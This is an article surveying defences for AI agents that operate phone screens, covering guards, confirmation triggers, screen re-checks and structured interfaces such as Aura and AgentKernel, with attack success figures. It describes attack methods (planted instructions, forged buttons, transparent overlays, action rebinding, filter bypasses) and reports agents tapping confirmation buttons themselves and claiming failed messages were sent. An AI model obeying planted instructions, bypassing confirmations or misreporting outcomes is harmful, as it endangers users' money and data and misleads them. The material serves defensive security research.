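Hu and colleagues also added a sentence to the agent's instructions warning that the screen might contain an attack. The warning often reduced the success of the strongest attacks by more than 30%, but in some set-ups it had no effect or made the attacks more successful. It also sometimes led the agent to make worse choices.

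Training can make a model more reliable at ignoring injected instructions. *MirrorGuard* (2026) addresses the agent's reasoning instead of its final answer. It describes how a model replaces an unsafe line of thought with a safer one, such as asking the user before running a risky system command or handing over control when a page requires a fingerprint. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) notes that safety training can make a model less capable and that developers have to repeat it as attacks change.

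*Mind the Gap* (2026), which introduced action rebinding, points out that neither filters nor training help against this attack, because the words on the screen are harmless.

### Rules derived from the user's request

A program can derive rules from the user's request before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. VeriSafe Agent, which Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, built on this idea, would turn the request to send Maria 40 dollars into something like

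recipient = Maria ∧ amount = 40 → Pay.

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the agent may pay only when both conditions hold. The system works as follows:

1. The app's developer lists the facts that matter, such as the recipient and the amount, and marks where the app changes them. Each set of facts takes five to ten lines of code.
2. GPT-4o translates the user's request into rules about these facts. A program checks the grammar, another model call turns the rules back into ordinary language, and a third compares the result with the request.
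3. When the agent tries to press a button, code inside the app intercepts the tap and reports what the tap would change.
4. Ordinary logic compares the change with the rules. A mismatch in an intermediate step produces a warning, because the agent may still be filling in the form. A mismatch in a critical step, such as the payment itself, blocks the tap.

Lee, Im and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions in 18 apps, after altering half of the instructions so that they no longer matched the recorded actions. The system classified 94.3% of cases correctly, or 98.3% when it could reuse a stored list of the relevant facts. With the stored list, it wrongly rejected four of 150 correct runs and missed one of 150 mismatches. Ordinary model-based review classified about 78% of cases correctly.

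The system also helped agents finish their work, because its feedback identified the exact condition they had not met. On 25 difficult tasks, the agent alone completed 10. With VeriSafe it completed 19, or 23 with the stored facts, while feedback from the model-based reviewers did not help it complete any of the tasks it had failed. Checking by logic also takes little computation, since the system needs a model only to write the rules, not at every step.

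The mismatches in this test were not attacks, but the rule about Maria should block a payment to anyone else, whatever caused the agent's mistake. Other attacks would get through. If the user asks the agent to find the price of dinner in a chat, the rules cannot specify the amount in advance. The rules also barely cover extra actions, such as texting the meeting time to a stranger after sending the requested email.

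The design has two further weaknesses. The agent's own model decides which steps are critical, so a deceived model might not mark the payment as critical. The system also treats two pieces of text as equal if their meanings are similar enough, which makes sense for "Jan 01" and "January 1st" but could let an attacker use an account name close to Maria's. The developer could probably fix both by marking the payment button as critical and requiring an exact match for the recipient.

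The dependence on developers is harder to remove. Lee, Im and colleagues had no access to the commercial apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand. In practice, each app's developer would have to help, and the developers who refused Doubao access to 151 apps are unlikely to do so.

### Guards that judge each action

A guard is a separate model or program that checks each proposed action and can block it. It needs no help from the app's developer, but it has to infer what the action will do.

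*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines fixed rules with a model. At each step, the rules check for unexpected changes to the phone's files and for sensitive text on the screen, such as card numbers or passwords. The model evaluates the screenshot and the action. In the standard version, an alarm from either marks the run as unsafe.

The researchers tested OS-Sentinel on 102 safe and 102 unsafe runs. The unsafe runs included harmful user requests, agent mistakes and planted instructions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, OS-Sentinel classified 71.7% of the runs correctly, compared with 60.2% for the judge alone and 50% for guessing. It was much worse at finding the step where a run became unsafe, scoring 31.4 on a scale where 100 means finding the exact step every time and near misses earn partial credit. This score matters more than the overall classification because a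 guard has to stop the harmful step itself.

With GPT-4o as the judge, adding the rules left accuracy unchanged at 60.8% but raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 56.0 to 66.1. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, these figures imply that the judge caught about 76% of the unsafe runs, up from 50%, but also flagged about 55% of the safe ones, up from 28%. Users would probably turn off a guard that flagged half of their ordinary tasks.

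To reduce false alarms, MobileGrail keeps a short record of details the user has permitted, conflicting instructions and completed operations, and updates it after every step. If the agent looks up a friend's number in WhatsApp and selects a different number several screens later, the guard can still detect the mismatch. It receives the request, the screen and the proposed action but not the agent's reasoning, so misleading reasoning cannot directly influence it.

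Zhang, Li and Chen tested several guards on 210 attacks, each paired with a harmless task in which the user had authorised the same kind of operation:

| Guard | Harmful steps recognised and blocked | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail (Qwen3.5-2B after training) | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5% | 75.7% |
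| OS-Sentinel with Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 57.1% |

OS-Sentinel did far worse than the model it was using, partly because it reacts to signs of risk, which are also present when the user has authorised a payment. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the other untrained guards received detailed safety rules with examples and OS-Sentinel did not.

The record of what the user authorised seems essential to MobileGrail. In a test on 35 pairs of identical actions, only one of which was authorised in each pair, a version with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs. Without the part about authorisation, it judged both correctly in only 7.

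MobileGrail also guarded an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B in the 110 cases of GhostEI-Bench. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58, though this could be due to chance. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because the guard often stopped an attack after it had begun. An unguarded agent based on GPT-6 Luna did at least as well, with 2 fully successful attacks, 7 partly successful ones and 67 completed tasks, so choosing a better model can help as much as adding a guard.

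MobileGrail runs on the phone, so private screens don't have to leave it. A compressed version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action and used 3.7 gigabytes of memory. That delay comes between the agent reading the screen and tapping it. Adding it to the 8.6-second gap that *PastForward* measured would raise the chance of at least one accidental screen change in those gaps during a 20-action task from about 25% to 36%, assuming one unexpected change every ten minutes.

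*SeerGuard* (2026) describes a guard that predicts what the phone would do after a proposed action and blocks the action if the result looks risky. The guard bases its prediction on the current screen, so a forged page would probably mislead it as well.

### When to ask the user

An agent can avoid both wrongly refusing a step and making a harmful tap by handing the step to the user, provided that it asks at the right time. If the model decides when to ask, an attacker who manipulates the screen can also stop it from asking. Action rebinding hides the real action from the model, and Zhang and colleagues warn that planted instructions can make a dangerous action look routine.

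They therefore recommend a trigger based on what the action does. For example, a bank's app could require a fingerprint whenever its payment function runs. The requirement would apply however the model interpreted the screen, and whether the agent was deceived, its tap was redirected or the user really wanted to pay.

An agent's own program can do something similar, but less reliably. Just before a tap, it can look up which element is at that position and, if the element sends money, deletes files or changes permissions, ask the user to confirm. This works only if the element's description is accurate. A malicious app can give its button a false description, but tapping that button cannot make the genuine bank app send money.

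The question must also require something the agent cannot provide, such as a fingerprint, because agents in the rebinding tests often pressed the confirmation button themselves. It should show the recipient and amount taken from the app rather than from the model's summary. The answer should apply only to that payment, which would prevent the kind of misdirected "yes" that SafeBreach obtained from Gemini users.

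Fixed triggers can be too blunt, since messaging a partner is rarely as risky as messaging a stranger. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticises rules that require confirmation for whole categories of commands, and trains a small model to decide whether to carry out an action, ask or refuse. *PhoneHarness* (2026) sorts test tasks into those an agent may complete, those that need confirmation first and those it should never do automatically. The test checks whether the agent acted before it had permission, which is more informative than checking whether its final answer sounded cautious.

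*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that actions with greater impact get stricter oversight and that agents prefer steps the user can reverse. For example, an agent could save an email as a draft and let the user send it. A learned guard would be useful alongside fixed triggers for payments and permissions, but it should not be able to switch them off, since it can also be wrong.

### A last look before the tap

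The agent can take a new screenshot just before it taps and cancel the tap if the screen has changed. If the agent asks the user a question first, this check has to come after the answer, because the screen can change while the user is deciding.

Xu designed such a check for desktop computers, combining three methods because each has weaknesses. Comparing whole screenshots catches large changes but also reacts to harmless animations. Comparing only the area around the target avoids most of those false alarms but misses changes elsewhere. Checking the list of open windows reveals new windows but not ones that were already open but hidden.

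If the new screenshot takes half a second, the chance of an accidental change during a 20-action task falls from about 25% to 2%. An attacker could still switch screens within that half-second, but would have to time the switch much more precisely. The check also misses a transparent window that was there all along, since both screenshots look the same.

If the agent starts again after every change on the screen, a moving advertisement or refreshing list could make it restart repeatedly. Persistent retrying also makes action rebinding easier, so an agent should retry after a small change within the same app, but stop and tell the user if an unexpected app has opened.

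### A hardened agent, before and after

Wu and colleagues combined several of these defences in Mobile-Agent-v2. They tied each tap more closely to the view tree and the elements on screen, required a stricter match between the user's instructions and on-screen text, and checked the screen before each action. They then repeated the AgentScan attacks:

| Attack | Successes before | Successes after |
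|---|---|---|
| Forged buttons and other elements | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Copied app icons | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Commands displayed on the screen | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Transparent overlay | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Pop-up just before the tap | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Malicious text in the request itself | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unusual character sequences that confuse the model | 2 of 10 | 0 |

The agent still used GPT-4o, so the large difference came from better engineering around the model. The altered tree had never fooled this agent, and it still didn't after the agent began to rely more on the tree.

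The remaining risk is uncertain because two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 56%. The attacks also stayed the same, whereas a real attacker could adapt to the new checks. The result for transparent overlays is surprising because the overlay changed neither the screenshot nor the tree. The hardened agent must have used some other information, perhaps a list of windows, or pressed the element without sending a touch to its position.

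The comparison covers only attacks, so a program that never tapped anything would have scored zero in every row. It does not measure how many ordinary tasks the stricter checks interrupted.

### Protections on phones already on sale

Blocking screenshots of sensitive pages keeps account details out of the images that the agent sends to its model, and it also stopped Doubao's screen capture. But the agent then can't help on those pages. Blocking also doesn't stop a counterfeit login page, because the attacker would leave that page readable. An agent with a record that its user's bank always blocks screenshots could treat a readable login page as a warning sign.

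A stronger measure is to refuse to operate banking and messaging apps, as Doubao does. This prevents the agent from choosing the wrong recipient in the genuine app, whatever it has read elsewhere. But it also rules out some of the tasks people might most want an assistant for, and it may not cover counterfeit versions of those apps.

ByteDance's restrictions are broad, while Google's depend more on the session. Google's certificate list and the user's approval of apps limit which apps Gemini can use, but not what it reads in them. Leaving the final payment to the user works best if a fixed rule triggers the handover. If Gemini's model has to recognise the checkout page, a misleading page could prevent the handover.

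Makers can also filter requests and actions on their own servers, which lets them respond to a new attack without updating every phone. In *When AI starts to take actions*, a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Shi examined such filters on a phone with a built-in agent. Despite safeguards around sensitive operations and personal data, Shi could steer the agent into actions that gave access to messages, photos and the agent's stored memory. The maker repeatedly strengthened the filters, but one technique still worked against the versions in place in February 2026.

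Shi also found a clear trade-off between security and usability. The talk's summary shows that attackers could get past the filters, but not how much protection the filters provided, because it gives no success rates or number of lost tasks. Server-side filters also require the phone to send what the agent sees to the maker, which reduces the user's privacy even when there is no attack.

### Safety gained and tasks lost

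The task completion rate is a poor measure of how much a defence harms an agent's normal performance. In *DIBench*, planted text raised the share of tasks in which AppAgent made a choice from 42.0% to 72.4%, because the agent spent less time comparing items. A defence that made the agent compare items as thoroughly as before would appear to reduce completion, even though some of the lost completions were choices that served the attacker. Tests should therefore measure correct results on clean tasks separately from resistance to attacks.

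The login-page calculation extends to guards. Let p be the share of tasks that contain an attack, B the benefit of a completed task and L the loss from a successful attack. If a guard blocks a share d of the attacks and a share f of the harmless tasks, it is worth using when

dpL > f(1 − p)B, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > (f / d) × (B / L).

With the invented values B = 1 and L = 500, MobileGrail (d = 0.762, f = 0.157) is worth using if more than about one task in 2,400 contains an attack. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the threshold is about one in 6,300. The harmless tasks in that test closely resembled attacks, so a guard would probably interrupt a smaller share of everyday tasks. But attackers who adapted to the guard would lower d.

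Asking the user instead of blocking the task changes the result much more than a better guard does. If each unnecessary question reduces the task's benefit by a twentieth and the user always answers correctly, MobileGrail's threshold falls to about one attack in 49,000 tasks. That supports using imperfect guards for payments, as long as they ask when in doubt. For a grocery order, where the loss might be only five times the benefit, a guard that blocked the task would be worthwhile only if at least about one order in 25 contained an attack.

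## Replacing the screen with structured interfaces

An agent that pays Maria through the screen has to find her name in a list, open the right page and press the right button, and an attacker can interfere with each step. The messaging app could instead offer a payment function that takes a recipient and an amount. The agent would call it with Maria's account and 40 dollars, and the app would report whether the payment went through. The agent would not need a screenshot, so the stranger's message in the conversation list would never reach the model.

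A structured interface replaces pictures and taps with named functions and fields. Agents on desktop computers and servers already use them widely, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to software tools. Zou and colleagues want phones to work the same way, and the paper describing their attacks on Doubao also proposes Aura, a phone operating system in which agents work through declared functions.

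### One booking through Aura

Aura divides the work among three kinds of program. A planning agent interprets the user's request but cannot operate other apps. Each app has its own agent, which runs in isolation and may be a simple function or a model that does its own reasoning. The Agent Kernel, a trusted module in the operating system, passes or blocks messages between the agents. The phone's hardware verifies this module at start-up, and no agent can run if the check fails.

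Suppose a user asks for a hotel room in Lisbon on Friday for at most 150 dollars:

1. The planning agent divides the request into a search, a choice, a reservation and a payment, and selects the hotel app's agent.
2. The trusted module checks that agent's identity card, which a central registry has signed. The card also limits what the agent may ever request. It might allow payments and contact with the hotel company's servers, but no access to the user's contacts.
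3. The hotel app's agent receives only the city, date and price limit. It returns a signed list of rooms.
4. The trusted module verifies the signature, marks the list as data for the planning model and labels it untrusted. Anything the planning agent derives from the list gets the same label.
5. The planning agent chooses a room and requests payment. The trusted module pauses the request because payment is a sensitive operation.
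6. The module checks the card's limits and the server's address. It asks the user to confirm, because the room and price came from untrusted data, and a separate model judges whether the payment fits the request and the steps so far.
7. The app reports the result, and the module records what happened in an encrypted log on the phone.

The identity card has a simple mathematical form:

card = Sign(ID ∥ K ∥ S).

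ID identifies the developer, the app and the user's account, K is the agent's public key, and S is the set of operations the agent may request. The symbol ∥ means the system joins these pieces before signing them. Because the signature covers all three, an attacker who keeps the hotel's identity but substitutes another key, or adds access to contacts, invalidates the card. The private key matching K stays in protected hardware.

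Almost every booking depends on a price the app supplies, so Aura would ask for confirmation almost every time. That is reasonable for payments, but the list of sensitive operations also includes every outgoing network request, and users would soon tire of approving those. Zou and colleagues do not report how many times Aura asked for confirmation.

They also describe an optional faster mode. After the system approves a type of operation, later operations of that type go ahead immediately while the check runs in the background. This mode is a poor choice for payments, because a check that finishes after the money has left can only warn the user.

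### Which attacks Aura would remove

| Earlier attack | Aura's protection | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit apps | Identity card tied to the app's code signature | The registry approves a dishonest developer |
| Forged buttons, copied pages and overlays | The agent does not read or tap the screen | An attacker imitates or covers the user's confirmation |
| Faint text and hidden screen elements | The app returns text directly | The user does not see the returned text |
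| Screen changes before a tap | The function call names the action and its target | The price changes between the search and the booking |
| Planted instructions | Untrusted labels and checks before sensitive actions | False information leads to a bad choice that looks normal |
| Apps mistaking the agent for malware | The agent has its own identity card | The app recognises the agent and still refuses |

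Structured interfaces have the clearest advantage against forged screens and redirected taps. A transparent window cannot intercept a function call, and opening another app cannot turn a hotel booking into a file deletion. These protections don't depend on the model detecting the attack.

The check-to-use gap remains, but it is less severe. If the room's price rises to 190 dollars after the search, the booking function should reject the old price instead of charging the new one. The app can do this by comparing two numbers, which is much easier than working out whether a change on the screen matters.

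Functions can also make it harder for the user to see what the agent is reading. With a screen-based agent, the user can open the live view and look at the same list of hotels. With functions, an app might instead return 30 hotel descriptions to the agent as text without displaying them, so the user would have to judge the final choice from the confirmation alone.

### What Aura's evaluation shows

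Zou and colleagues tested Aura and two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, the benchmark that mixes planted instructions with other risks:

| | Doubao standard | Doubao pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| High-risk tasks with a harmful result | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
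| Planted-instruction tasks with a harmful result | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | Not reported |
| Average time per task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

The paper calls every harmful result a successful attack, but Doubao resisted all ten planted instructions. It failed only on the other 35 high-risk tasks, which involved private information, offensive content, bias and ethical problems. The standard version failed 54% of those tasks and the pro version 51%.

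In one of the paper's case studies, the user asked the agent to complete a memo about making an illegal chemical. In another, the agent had to forward a memo that contained a passcode and a note saying not to share it. Doubao completed the first memo and leaked the passcode from the second, while Aura blocked both actions. A guard attached to a screen-reading agent might also have blocked them.

Zou and colleagues argue that Aura also benefited from receiving the memo's full text, because a model reading a picture can overlook a small warning. That is plausible, but they did not test this separately. Aura protected the passcode by following the note in the memo, which shows that an agent cannot ignore every instruction in its data. Following a note that only restricts the agent is fairly safe, although an attacker could use similar notes to block legitimate actions.

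The large difference in harmful results is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in completed low-risk tasks is less certain, since six or seven extra successes out of 35 are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Aura failed two of these tasks, one because it called the same function repeatedly until it ran out of time, and the other because its model-based check wrongly blocked a harmless action.

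The cause of Aura's advantage is harder to establish because the two systems differed in model, interface and safety checks. Aura used Gemini 3 Flash on a simulated phone with mock app functions, while Doubao used its own model with real screens. Mock functions also avoid some of the delays and errors of real apps, so the sixfold to sevenfold increase in speed may not carry over to a real phone.

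Structured results make an agent much less likely to report a failed action as successful. When Doubao tried to send a text from a phone without a SIM card, both versions reported success even though the screen showed that the message had failed. If a function returns "failed", the system can check that result without relying on the model to interpret an icon.

In the evaluation, one complete prototype, Aura, avoided many harmful actions without refusing most ordinary tasks. The results do not show that Aura resists planted instructions better than Doubao, because Zou and colleagues do not say which kinds of high-risk task Aura failed. Both of its failures could have been planted-instruction tasks. They also scored no attacks that used counterfeit apps, forged pages or overlays. The argument that Aura would stop those attacks rests on its design, and is strong for overlays on an app's buttons.

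### Keeping the screen as a fallback

*AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) takes a more gradual approach. It describes a modified version of Android that lets an agent use app functions, text commands, a structured description of the screen or the rendered screen. The agent can choose a direct method when one exists and fall back to the screen for older apps.

AOHP also hides private data from the agent. Instead of a card number, the agent receives a placeholder labeled as a payment card number. When a payment needs the number, a trusted part of the system checks the intended use, asks for approval if necessary and enters the number itself. The system tracks the data as it moves between apps and checks it again before it leaves the phone.

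Giving the agent placeholders and having a trusted component fill in the real values would make it harder for an attacker to steal a stored password or card number through a planted message. The agent could still mistake a copied login page for the real one, but the trusted component could block the password if it checked which app was receiving it. Placeholders do less to prevent a payment to the wrong person, because the agent can select a recipient without seeing the card number.

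The researchers tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AOHP and on ordinary Android. Its average completion rate on 30 tasks, with partial credit for unfinished tasks, rose from 54.4% on ordinary Android to 75.6% on AOHP. On the 11 tasks that the agent completed in both settings, AOHP reduced the total time from 33.9 to 18.9 minutes and the amount of text the agent processed by about half.

This is a better comparison of interfaces than Aura's because the same agent ran on both AOHP and ordinary Android, but Zhao and colleagues wrote the tasks to match the abilities they had added to AOHP. Five tasks, for example, depended on catching a notification, and AOHP stores notifications that would otherwise disappear. The agent fully solved nine tasks only on AOHP and two only on ordinary Android. That favours AOHP, but chance could explain some of the difference.

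There is much less evidence about security. The researchers built one payment app, marked its sensitive fields and ran five checks, such as whether the agent saw a placeholder and whether a transfer required consent. AOHP passed all five. This shows that the mechanisms worked in an app designed for them, but the researchers didn't try to deceive the agent. The stored notifications could also give attackers more opportunities, as in SafeBreach's attack on Gemini.

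### Controlling a phone with text commands

An agent can avoid the screen even if apps declare no functions. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, gave coding agents access to Android's command line through the debugging link. The agents received only text, without screenshots or accessibility trees, and returned commands.

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 71.8% of tasks in AndroidWorld and 51.9% in MobileWorld, two benchmarks of everyday phone tasks. The best screen-based agent that the researchers ran themselves, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, completed 69.3% and 43.2%. Another screen-based system reportedly scored 77.6% on AndroidWorld, but the researchers could not reproduce that score because the system's developers had not released their test code.

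The results show that command-line control can compete with screen-based control, but it's unclear how much the interface contributed, because Opus 4.7 is a much more capable general model than the screen-based agents that Gu and colleagues tested.

On 45 new kinds of task, agents using the command line succeeded 61% to 69% of the time, compared with 22% to 33% for screen-based agents. In one task, the agent had to find out whether anyone had texted the user during the previous day's meetings, which requires combining messages with calendar entries. The researchers chose these tasks because they are poorly suited to screen-based agents, so the gap does not represent ordinary phone use.

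Forged buttons and faint text have no effect on an agent that never sees the screen. But broad command-line access creates a different risk, and Gu and colleagues report no security tests. In their example of deleting a video, the screen-based agent goes through a confirmation step, while the command-line agent lists the files, deletes the video and lists the files again. If a planted message led the command-line agent to delete something else, there might be no confirmation step to stop it.

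A declared function is safer than a command line because the app can limit what the function does and ask for approval. A command line gives the agent privileges closer to Doubao's broad ones, but the agent uses text commands instead of taps. Each command would need strict limits before a command line was suitable for an ordinary user's phone.

### Instructions in returned text

The strongest security objection to structured interfaces is that a function can return text written by an attacker. A hotel description might contain an instruction to the agent or a false claim that a cheaper hotel has closed. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini worked this way.

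Aura marks returned text as data and tells the planning model not to follow instructions in it. This works only if the model follows that rule, so Zou and colleagues overstate the protection when they conclude that such instructions cannot change the agent's course. The checks before payments and other sensitive actions protect better, because the trusted module applies them even if the model follows planted instructions.

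Those checks may still miss a bad choice that fits the user's request. If a false claim leads the agent to book the attacker's hotel, the price can be within the user's limit and the payment can go to an approved server. The confirmation would show the hotel's name, but the user might have no reason to reject it.

Labels are also hard to apply to a language model's reasoning. The model reads the user's request and the hotel descriptions together, so the descriptions could influence anything it writes afterwards. Labelling all of that output untrusted would be safe but would lead to constant questions to the user, while labelling too little of it would let an attacker's claim pass as the user's preference.

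In September, members of the Aura team published *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a broader design for AI agents that addresses this difficulty. Suppose a conversation contains a private email, text from a hotel's website and the user's preference for quiet rooms. A simple system would combine their labels and treat everything as both secret and untrusted. AgentKernel instead identifies which pieces of the conversation support each stored fact, so the preference for quiet rooms can remain trusted while a claim from the website stays untrusted.

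This would make the labels more useful, but it depends on tracing each fact to the right source. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary and receives too much trust. AgentKernel therefore also limits permissions independently of the labels:

permitted actions = D ∩ O ∩ C.

D is what the developer allows, O is what the person or organisation running the agent allows, and C is what the current situation allows. The symbol ∩ means an action must be in all three sets. If the developer allows searching, booking and reading contacts, but the person running the agent allows only searching and booking, a planted instruction cannot give the agent access to contacts. It could still make the agent misuse the booking function.

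AgentKernel also compares what the agent says it did with a record of what it actually did. This could catch an agent that claimed to have sent a message when the function had failed. But the design relies partly on language models as filters, which can make mistakes. Full tests of its speed and security are still pending, so AgentKernel is best treated as a detailed proposal.

### App functions on current phones

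Google is building a simpler system called AppFunctions. It is part of Android 16 and lets developers declare actions such as creating a note or playing a song. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares participating apps to MCP servers that run on the phone. An assistant can search Android's list of available functions and call them. For example, InfoQ (2026) describes a user asking Gemini to find pictures of their cat.

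Google's technical reference, *android.app.appfunctions*, describes AppFunctions as a beta or experimental feature, and developers must apply to a preview programme to publish functions for Gemini. When Google announced screen automation for Gemini, 9to5Google described AppFunctions as one of Android's two approaches, so functions supplement the screen for now.

Only trusted agents with system privileges have access, and Google requires callers to hold a dedicated permission, so an ordinary malicious app should be unable to call another app's functions. Because Android controls which agents can make a call, apps get some of the assurance that Aura's identity cards would provide. The restriction also favours assistants that come with the phone over independent ones such as AutoGLM.

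Restricting who can call an app's functions does not make the app's information trustworthy. Developers write the descriptions that the agent relies on to choose a function. A dishonest developer could exaggerate what a function does or plant an instruction in its description. The agent should treat descriptions from unfamiliar apps as cautiously as other outside text.

Apple's comparable framework, App Intents, lets developers declare actions for Siri and the Shortcuts app. Declared actions are especially important on iPhones because an ordinary app cannot tap through other apps. They would avoid many forged-screen attacks for the same reason as on Android, but an action that returned a stranger's message could still deliver an injected instruction.

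### Whether app makers will take part

Structured interfaces need more cooperation from app makers than screen-based agents do, because an agent cannot call a function that the developer has not provided. The 151 apps that refused Doubao suggest that many companies will hesitate to provide these functions.

Google argues that developers will benefit because people increasingly want an assistant to complete tasks for them. According to Thurrott's *Google Outlines How AI Agents Will Interact with Android Apps*, the company told developers that success would depend less on getting users to open an app and more on completing users' tasks. Zou and colleagues similarly expect apps to compete to serve agents instead of competing for users' attention.

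This argument is more convincing for some businesses than for others. A taxi company earns money when an agent books a ride, whether or not the passenger sees its app. A social network that depends on advertising loses ad views when an agent reads posts for the user. Shops are in between, because an easy order brings in money but a customer who never browses may buy less.

Functions give developers more control than screen automation. A bank could let an agent check a balance and prepare a transfer but reserve the final approval for the customer. A shop could also pay for its place in an agent's results or promote its own products. Those offers would come through an authentic function, so an identity check would not show whether they were good for the user.

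### Who would run the identity registry

Zou and colleagues suggest that operating-system companies, phone makers and other interested groups could run one registry, or a federation of several, to decide which developers and agents receive Aura's identity cards. The registry would also review requested permissions, for example by refusing camera access to a calculator, and cancel the cards of agents that broke the rules.

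Google is an obvious candidate to run the registry because it already verifies Android developers and registers their apps' signing keys. But Google also makes Gemini, so it would have a commercial interest in decisions about competing assistants. Phone makers in China might be unwilling to depend on Google's registry, and if they used separate ones, the registries would have to agree on whose cards to accept.

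A central registry is also an attractive target. In *AgentKernel*, Zou and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who stole its signing key could forge any agent's identity. They suggest dividing the power to sign among several parties, which would make theft harder, or keeping a public record of the cards issued, which would help people discover false ones. Neither measure would prevent a registry from approving a dishonest developer by mistake.

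### When agents have to return to the screen

Many tasks involve several apps, and one missing function can force the agent to use the screen. Suppose 80% of apps offer the functions an agent needs, and a task uses three apps chosen independently. The chance that the agent can avoid the screen entirely is 0.8³, or about 51%. The figure could be higher if the most popular apps offered these functions first.

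Some tasks are also difficult to express as commands. Gu and colleagues found that 13 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks still needed the screen or another form of direct interaction, such as drawing by hand or taking a photo, even with complete command-line solutions prepared in advance. Developers could provide functions for some of these tasks, but an agent that must interpret a picture can still be deceived by it.

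If an agent automatically retries an action through the screen when a function fails, an attacker could bypass the function's protections by making it fail. A slow connection could cause the same loss of protection without any attacker.

A system could reduce this risk by preventing the agent from using the screen for sensitive actions. The agent could browse hotels on the screen if no search function was available, but hand the task to the user if the payment function failed. Passwords and permission changes need the same restriction, because mistakes with them can affect the user long after the task ends.
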